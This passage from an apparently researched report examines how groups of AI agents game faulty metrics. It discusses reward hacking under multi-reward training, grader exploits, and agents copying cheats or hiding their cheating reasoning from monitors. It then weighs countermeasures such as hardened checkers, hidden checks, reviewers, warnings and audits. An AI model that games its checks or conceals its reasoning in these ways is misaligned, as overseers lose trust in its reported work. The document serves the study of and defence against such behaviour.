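With 100 agents and *p* = 0.1, the standard deviation of the share that games the metric is 3 percentage points if the agents act independently and 30 if they all do the same thing. The average is 10% in both cases, but in the second either no agent games the metric or all of them do. The value of ρ is unknown. DeepMind's mathematical agents behaved differently even though they shared a model. Human staff aren't independent, since cheating in Chicago clustered within schools. GAIN ran each model five times on every scenario, so its records could help estimate ρ, but it compared only the overall shares of each choice.

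AI agents are observably faster and more numerous than people, and no human department could match the pace of OpenAI's swarm. Agents can therefore do more harm in total even if they game a metric at a lower rate per decision. Under the HireWatch memo, a person chose about 2.9 unlawful questions per interview. A model that chose unlawful questions at a rate of 1% would average only 0.25 per interview, but if it prepared 20 times as many interviews, it would choose five for every 2.9 the person chose.

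The claim that AI agents suffer little fatigue rests mainly on argument. None of the comparisons followed people and agents through a long working day, when fatigue would matter most. Inattention clearly affected the people in HireWatch, even though their task took only about 10 to 15 minutes. Models also have lapses, such as when one returned 521 question numbers after being asked for 25. Agents can also cut corners without getting tired, as the vending-machine agents did.

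AI agents have no personal liability. A manager can dismiss an employee who falsifies records, and a court can punish them, but an agent's operator bears the consequences of its actions. It seems reasonable to expect this to make agents less careful, and the finding that machine agents are more willing than people to follow unethical instructions is consistent with that. But the participants in HireWatch and GAIN had no real liability either, and a large fine on the company was enough to make Gemini 3 Flash obey the environmental rule. Testing the effect of liability would require varying it while keeping the task the same, which none of these experiments did.

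### What a fair comparison would need

To compare human and AI teams under the same bonus scheme, researchers would need a task with a faulty score and a separate measure of the true objective. Only the faulty score would determine the bonus. The people and agents would need the same information, ways to communicate and opportunities to refuse or ask for help.

The human teams would also need real money at stake. *M3-BENCH* (2026) compares people and models in games that mix cooperation and competition, using the same interface and rules for both. Under its plan, the 50 human participants would earn an hourly wage, so they would have little to gain from a higher score. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) has a better design. It put 216 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips, and paid each a bonus equal to the value they gained in one of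 their games. Groups of AI agents then played from the same starting positions. The game has no faulty measure to exploit, but researchers could add one.

Matching the bonus for AI agents is harder because a promise of money in the prompt tests how a model responds to words, while a training reward changes the model itself. The experiment should therefore test the two separately. *Artificial Effort* (2026) studies promised pay by independently varying whether the prompt offers money for each correct answer and whether it asks the model to behave like a human. This helps separate a model's response to pay from its imitation of how people respond to pay.

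Each kind of team would also need a version without a bonus. If *G* is the rate of gaming, the quantity of interest is

$$(G_{\text{AI, bonus}} - G_{\text{AI, none}}) - (G_{\text{people, bonus}} - G_{\text{people, none}})$$

For the HireWatch memo, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose by 63.4 percentage points and the professionals' rose by 10.4, so the same subtraction gives 53 points. For a model that stayed at zero, it gives about −10. Averaging across the models would hide this difference, so the experiment would need to test several models separately. It would also need enough teams of each model, because members of one team influence each other and don't count as independent results.

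The basis for the bonus should vary between individual scores, a shared score and a contest with one winner. The contest would be a new comparison. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed fifteen comparisons of people and models in strategic games and found none that covered contests in which everyone spends resources to compete but only some win.

The hardest choice is where to set the target. If the agents can reach it honestly and the people can't, a difference in gaming may only reflect a difference in ability. Researchers could base the target on a pilot study, as Schweitzer and colleagues did, and set it at the same percentile of people's scores and of each model's scores. The targets would then be equally difficult, but the bonus schemes would differ. Running the experiment once with a shared target and once with separate targets would show how much of any gap in gaming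 comes from ability and how much from a greater readiness to game.

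## Designing and checking measures for groups of agents

A company whose AI agents game their measures can change the measures, strengthen the checker, add a reviewer or restrict the group as a whole. Most of the evidence on measures and checkers comes from agents that worked alone, while the best tests of review and warnings used groups.

### Several metrics instead of one

If a ticket count ignores recurring problems, the company can measure those too. But it then has to combine the measures into one reward, and training may optimize only one of them.

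Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show how this happens in GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at the same task. When designers simply add up the rewards, those that vary most between attempts have the most influence. If the rewards are uncorrelated and reward *i* has standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub>, its correlation with the training signal is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}}$$

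With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a model based on Llama 3.2 raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was in English and scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO rescales each reward separately before adding them, so that they have roughly equal influence. With MO-GRPO, the model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. An AI judge that played no part in training preferred its translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% under ordinary GRPO.

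Giving two rewards equal influence is not enough when one is much easier to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for answers shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

| Training reward | Problems with a correct answer in four attempts | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
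|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum of the two rewards | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 20.2% |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

With the summed rewards, the model learned to give a bare guess. Li and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two strategies. One always earns the easy reward. The other aims for the hard reward and succeeds with probability ρ. A response also has some chance η of earning both rewards, whichever strategy the model uses. If each reward is worth 1, the easy strategy earns more on average by

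$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

This is positive unless the hard strategy always succeeds or the two rewards always occur together. Even with ρ = 0.9, training in this model ends with the easy strategy, whichever strategy the agent preferred at first.

MO-GRPO corrects for differences in scale between rewards, but not for differences in how hard they are to improve. It probably worked on translation because the accuracy score gave credit for partial improvement, whereas a mathematics answer is either right or wrong.

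Giving the easy reward a smaller weight doesn't reliably solve the problem either. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so if all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong and only one is short, the short one still scores well above the rest after the division, however small the weight on brevity. Li and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant second reward for giving a negative number as the answer, although negative answers were correct on only about 5% of problems. A weight of 0.1 did no harm to the 4-billion-parameter model, but a smaller model eventually gave almost only negative answers at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5.

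Paying only for answers that were both correct and short also produced nine-token guesses, probably because a long correct solution earned nothing. The method in the last row of the table avoids this. If *P* is 1 for a correct answer and *A* is 1 for a short one, the reward is

$$P \cdot \frac{1 + A}{2}$$

The reward is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a long correct answer and 1 for a short correct answer. This scheme lowered accuracy by about five percentage points compared with rewarding correctness alone.

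The designers must decide which reward should control the others. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes its output least, because they expect shortcuts to involve unusual behaviour. This method picked correctness in all their tests, but they warn that a small change does not guarantee a good measure. The controlling reward should be the one that is hardest to fake. On the support desk, using the ticket count would be a mistake, because a sham closure would then unlock all the other rewards.

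A mixture of individual and team scores is also a sum of rewards, so it could drift in the same way, though these experiments trained only single models.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Designers can also protect a faulty measure by limiting how far training can move an agent from behaviour they already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually choose a proxy because it works under ordinary behaviour. In traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times as long as people drive normally.

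Under one definition of reward hacking, a proxy is *correlated* if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that a trusted "base" policy encounters. An agent hacks the proxy if optimising it leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieves. This definition is narrow, because an agent could game its measure a good deal and still do better than the base policy.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward for departing from the base policy, which they show guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A more strongly correlated proxy needs a smaller penalty. Developers of language models already use a penalty like this, but it usually compares the actions that the two policies choose. Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the policies reach each combination of situation and action, since a small change in actions can lead to very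 different situations. They also measure the distance differently, with

$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\mu_{\text{agent}}(x)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(x)} - 1$$

where μ(*x*) is how often a policy reaches combination *x*.

Suppose human staff make sham closures on 0.1% of days and an agent makes them every day. If we treat each day as a single choice, the KL divergence, which is the usual measure of distance, is about 6.9, and χ² is 999. If staff made sham closures on half of days instead, the two values would be about 0.7 and 1. The χ² penalty is therefore much harsher than the KL penalty on behaviour that was rare under the base policy, where the designers have the least evidence that the proxy works. It has much the same purpose as the quantiliser's cap on probabilities.

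Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and language-model training from human preferences. Their penalty led to higher true reward than the usual penalty in all four, and the usual penalty was hard to tune in some. The method has two weaknesses for groups. Like a quantiliser, it preserves any gaming that the trusted policy has already learned. Also, a proxy that works when one agent changes its behaviour may fail when a hundred change together, because they create situations for each other in which nobody has measured the correlation.

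### Strengthening the checker

Thaman compared ordinary test environments with hardened ones. In the ordinary version, agents could read folders that contained grading scripts and related data, as is common in public benchmarks. The hardened version restricted what agents could read, protected the grading files, rejected badly formed answers, checked each step and randomised intermediate results.

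Hardening reduced the average exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, from 6.5% to 0.8% (95% confidence interval for the reduction 4.8 to 6.6 points). Agents completed 82.8% of tasks after hardening and 83.2% before, a difference that could be due to chance. No single change achieved the full reduction in exploits; the stricter grading rules and protected files reduced them by 41.5% on their own, and the reading restrictions by 36.9%.

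One run shows why success rates barely changed. An agent had to find certain records in a large log, but it discovered a file of precomputed answers and copied them. When Thaman removed the file, the same agent searched the log as intended. Removing a shortcut works well when the agent can do the task, but if the task is impossible, the agent may just look for another exploit, as in OpenAI's swarm.

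Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle faults. When the checker is itself a trained model, updating it against each new exploit may not help either. Wang and colleagues warn that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots. As with quantilisers, a low exploit rate for each agent can still mean a high risk for a group. If each of 100 independent agents has a 0.8% chance of using an exploit, the chance that at least one does is about 55%.

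### A second check that earns nothing

A stricter check can be useful even if it never affects an agent's reward. Hu and colleagues kept a strict checker out of training. In one set of runs, where the models' instructions described the exploits, the pass rate on the weak checker rose during training while the rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Without the strict checker, these runs would have looked like rapid progress. Instructions that prohibited the exploits delayed and reduced gaming but did not prevent it, so a prohibition that works on a finished model may fail when training rewards breaking it.

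If the designers add the strict check's result to the reward, the check is no longer independent, because training can then exploit its faults too. Keeping the result out of the reward protects the check only partly, because developers who discard every model that fails it are still selecting for models that pass, though much more slowly than training does.

The same caution applies to monitors that read an agent's reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues, in work that Vaid cites, found that penalising agents for visible reasoning about cheating can teach them to hide it. These monitors also miss some cases. In Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning gave no explicit rationale for 28% of their exploits.

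Hidden checks may make agents somewhat more likely to cheat. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result agents could not verify themselves. Thaman suggests that agents are more likely to take shortcuts when they cannot tell whether their honest work is good enough. Longer chains are also harder, which could also explain the rise. If Thaman is right, agents should have a visible test for ordinary mistakes as well as a hidden one for gaming.

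### Reviewing the work

Hu and colleagues also tested code review in a setup where one of their gaming models acted as a planner and advised clean coders. In *self-review*, each coder had to check before submitting whether its program solved the problem for any valid input or merely exploited the grader, and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced gaming in every model tested, but most models still gamed some problems. The coder reviewed its work in the same conversation as the planner's advice, which may have limited the benefit.

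Separate reviewers worked better, blocking most gamed programs when they acted as the final check. However, most reviewers let more of these programs through when they also saw a message that all automated tests had passed, even though the exploits were designed to pass those tests. Hiding the message improves review with almost no effort.

In another version, a rejected program went back to the planner and coder with the reviewer's comments, up to four times. Every reviewer reduced the number of gamed programs delivered, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. But even these reviewers rejected some genuine solutions, which costs time and can also help gaming spread. In Hu and colleagues' theory, the propagation factor *R* determines whether a small amount of gaming grows as work passes from agent to agent. With a reviewer it becomes

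$$R_{\text{reviewed}} = R \cdot \frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

where *a*<sub>H</sub> is the share of gamed submissions the reviewer accepts and *a*<sub>N</sub> is the share it accepts of other work that passed the tests. The highest estimate of *R* in their experiments was 3.40.

| Gamed work accepted | Other work accepted | *R* after review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0.76 | Gaming declines |
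| 20% | 50% | 1.36 | Gaming grows |

Both reviewers catch the same share of cheats. The harsher one fails because it also rejects so much honest work that the cheats it misses make up a larger share of what it accepts.

### Rejected cheats and honest warnings

The formula assumes that rejected work never reaches the next agent. In Vaid's experiment, rejected work stayed in the shared record. The reviewer had approved only one of the 172 cheats that agents saw, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated.

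The natural remedy is to remove exposed cheats from the record, but Vaid leaves testing this to future research. Removing them would probably help, since agents copied methods even without any sign of approval. It would not eliminate every cause of cheating, because some agents cheated after seeing only that honest teammates had failed a faulty test. A company would need to keep the removed material somewhere agents can't read it, so that auditors can still look for copies of it.

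Vaid did test warnings. An honest teammate posted a chat message that named the faulty test and restated the rule.

| Situation | Without a warning | With one warning | With two warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with one cheater | 61 of 80 cheated | 12 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Networks of 256 agents, after three rounds | 30% | 12% | – |

Many honest agents in the networks posted warnings, so the second row shows the combined effect of their warnings, not the effect of a single message.

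The record in these tests did not label the cheat as accepted. With that label, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% without it. Placement also mattered, since a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without it. Vaid therefore recommends warning the team before the system accepts the work, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. In DeepMind's swarm, by contrast, the library published each false proof as soon as the weak checker accepted it.

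The researcher arranged for these warnings to appear, so the results don't show how often agents would post them unprompted. The warnings were also all true, but agents that compete for credit might learn to post false ones about their rivals.

### Rules for the whole group

A shared ledger can cap the total that a group of agents spends, as with compensation in the simulated customer-service department, but it has to reserve money when an agent requests it. Otherwise two agents could both see that $30 of a $40 cap has been spent and each pay out another $10, bringing the total to $50. Ma and colleagues' repair of that department's controls is encouraging, but they tested it with only one model. A cap on the total can also be unfair, because early customers may use up money that later ones need more.

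Neither swarm shows whether monitored reporting channels work, because nobody read the complaints in DeepMind's run in time and OpenAI's agents found no way to complain. The DeepMind run shows how fast a response would have to be. If the 34 false proofs arrived at a steady rate over 27 minutes, someone who froze the library ten minutes after the first would have prevented about 21 of them. The person on duty therefore needs the authority to stop the system before investigating, and the company must accept that mistaken reports will sometimes interrupt it.

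**Graduated sanctions** begin with a mild penalty and become harsher with each offence. For an AI agent, the steps might be closer review, then less work, then no access to the shared record. Neither Vaid nor Hu and colleagues tested such a sequence. The closest evidence is the audit notice in Vaid's record, which reduced copying but combined a reversal with a penalty, so we can't tell which mattered. Mild penalties also call for caution, because one model in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment obeyed less often once it knew that the fine was small and unlikely. A first step that reduces an agent's access may be safer than one that resembles a price for breaking the rule.

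### A design for the support desk

Suppose the support desk has five agents with ten units of effort each. A design could combine a reachable target, a reward for helping the team, a limit on the total and a random audit.

The target is six tickets per agent, or 30 for the desk. An agent can meet it honestly and have four units left for fixing causes. The reward rises with each ticket up to the target. If it all came at the target, an agent one ticket short could gain far more than a point from one sham ticket.

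Most of the reward, 60%, depends on the team's count. Let *s*<sub>i</sub> be agent *i*'s count and *S* the desk's total, both without any shams that the audit catches. If *k*<sub>i</sub> is the number of the agent's shams caught and *F* is the fine for each, the reward is

$$r_i = 0.4\min(s_i, 6) + 0.6\min(S, 30) - F k_i$$

A sham closure adds one to both counts, so below the targets it is worth 1 point. If the audit catches it with probability *p*, the agent loses the point and pays the fine. The expected gain is

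$$(1-p)\cdot 1 - pF$$

so a sham stops paying when

$$pF > 1-p$$

The fine must exceed 4 when *p* = 0.2 and 99 when *p* = 0.01. The table uses *p* = 0.2 and *F* = 5 for the case where the agent and the desk are both below target.

| Action | Own count | Team count | Reward without audit | Expected reward with audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on a hard ticket | +1 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Write a note that helps a colleague | −1 | +2 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
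| Make a sham closure | +1 | +1 | +1 | −0.2 |

A rare large fine and a frequent small one affect training differently, even though the formula treats them as equivalent. With *p* = 0.01, training rewards an agent for an average of 99 shams before an audit catches one. Agents should therefore learn honesty faster from frequent audits with moderate fines. However, frequent audits cost more, and each mistaken finding against an honest agent weakens the incentive to do real work.

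Copying makes the audit more effective if auditors search for other uses of any method they catch. Suppose ten shams use the same method and the audit has a 20% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the company then reverses and fines all ten, any fine above about 0.12 is enough. This depends on recognising the copies, which would be harder if agents rewrote the method as they passed it on.

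A total limit could allow the desk five closures a day without the customer's confirmation. The same limit applied to each of the five agents would allow 25. If 10% of customers with solved problems never reply, a desk that honestly closes 30 tickets a day will go over the limit on about 7% of days, and some real closures will have to wait. In return, at most five sham closures can get through unconfirmed in a day, even if every agent cheats and the audit fails.

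The instructions should still prohibit sham closures, because agents that read only about the fine may assume such closures are allowed as long as they accept it. They should also tell agents what to do with their spare effort, since the reward gives no credit for fixing the causes of problems. The company could add a bonus for fewer repeat contacts and, as in Li and colleagues' method, give it only for confirmed closures. An agent might then pester customers to confirm that their problem is solved, so the auditors would need to check with some of those customers directly.
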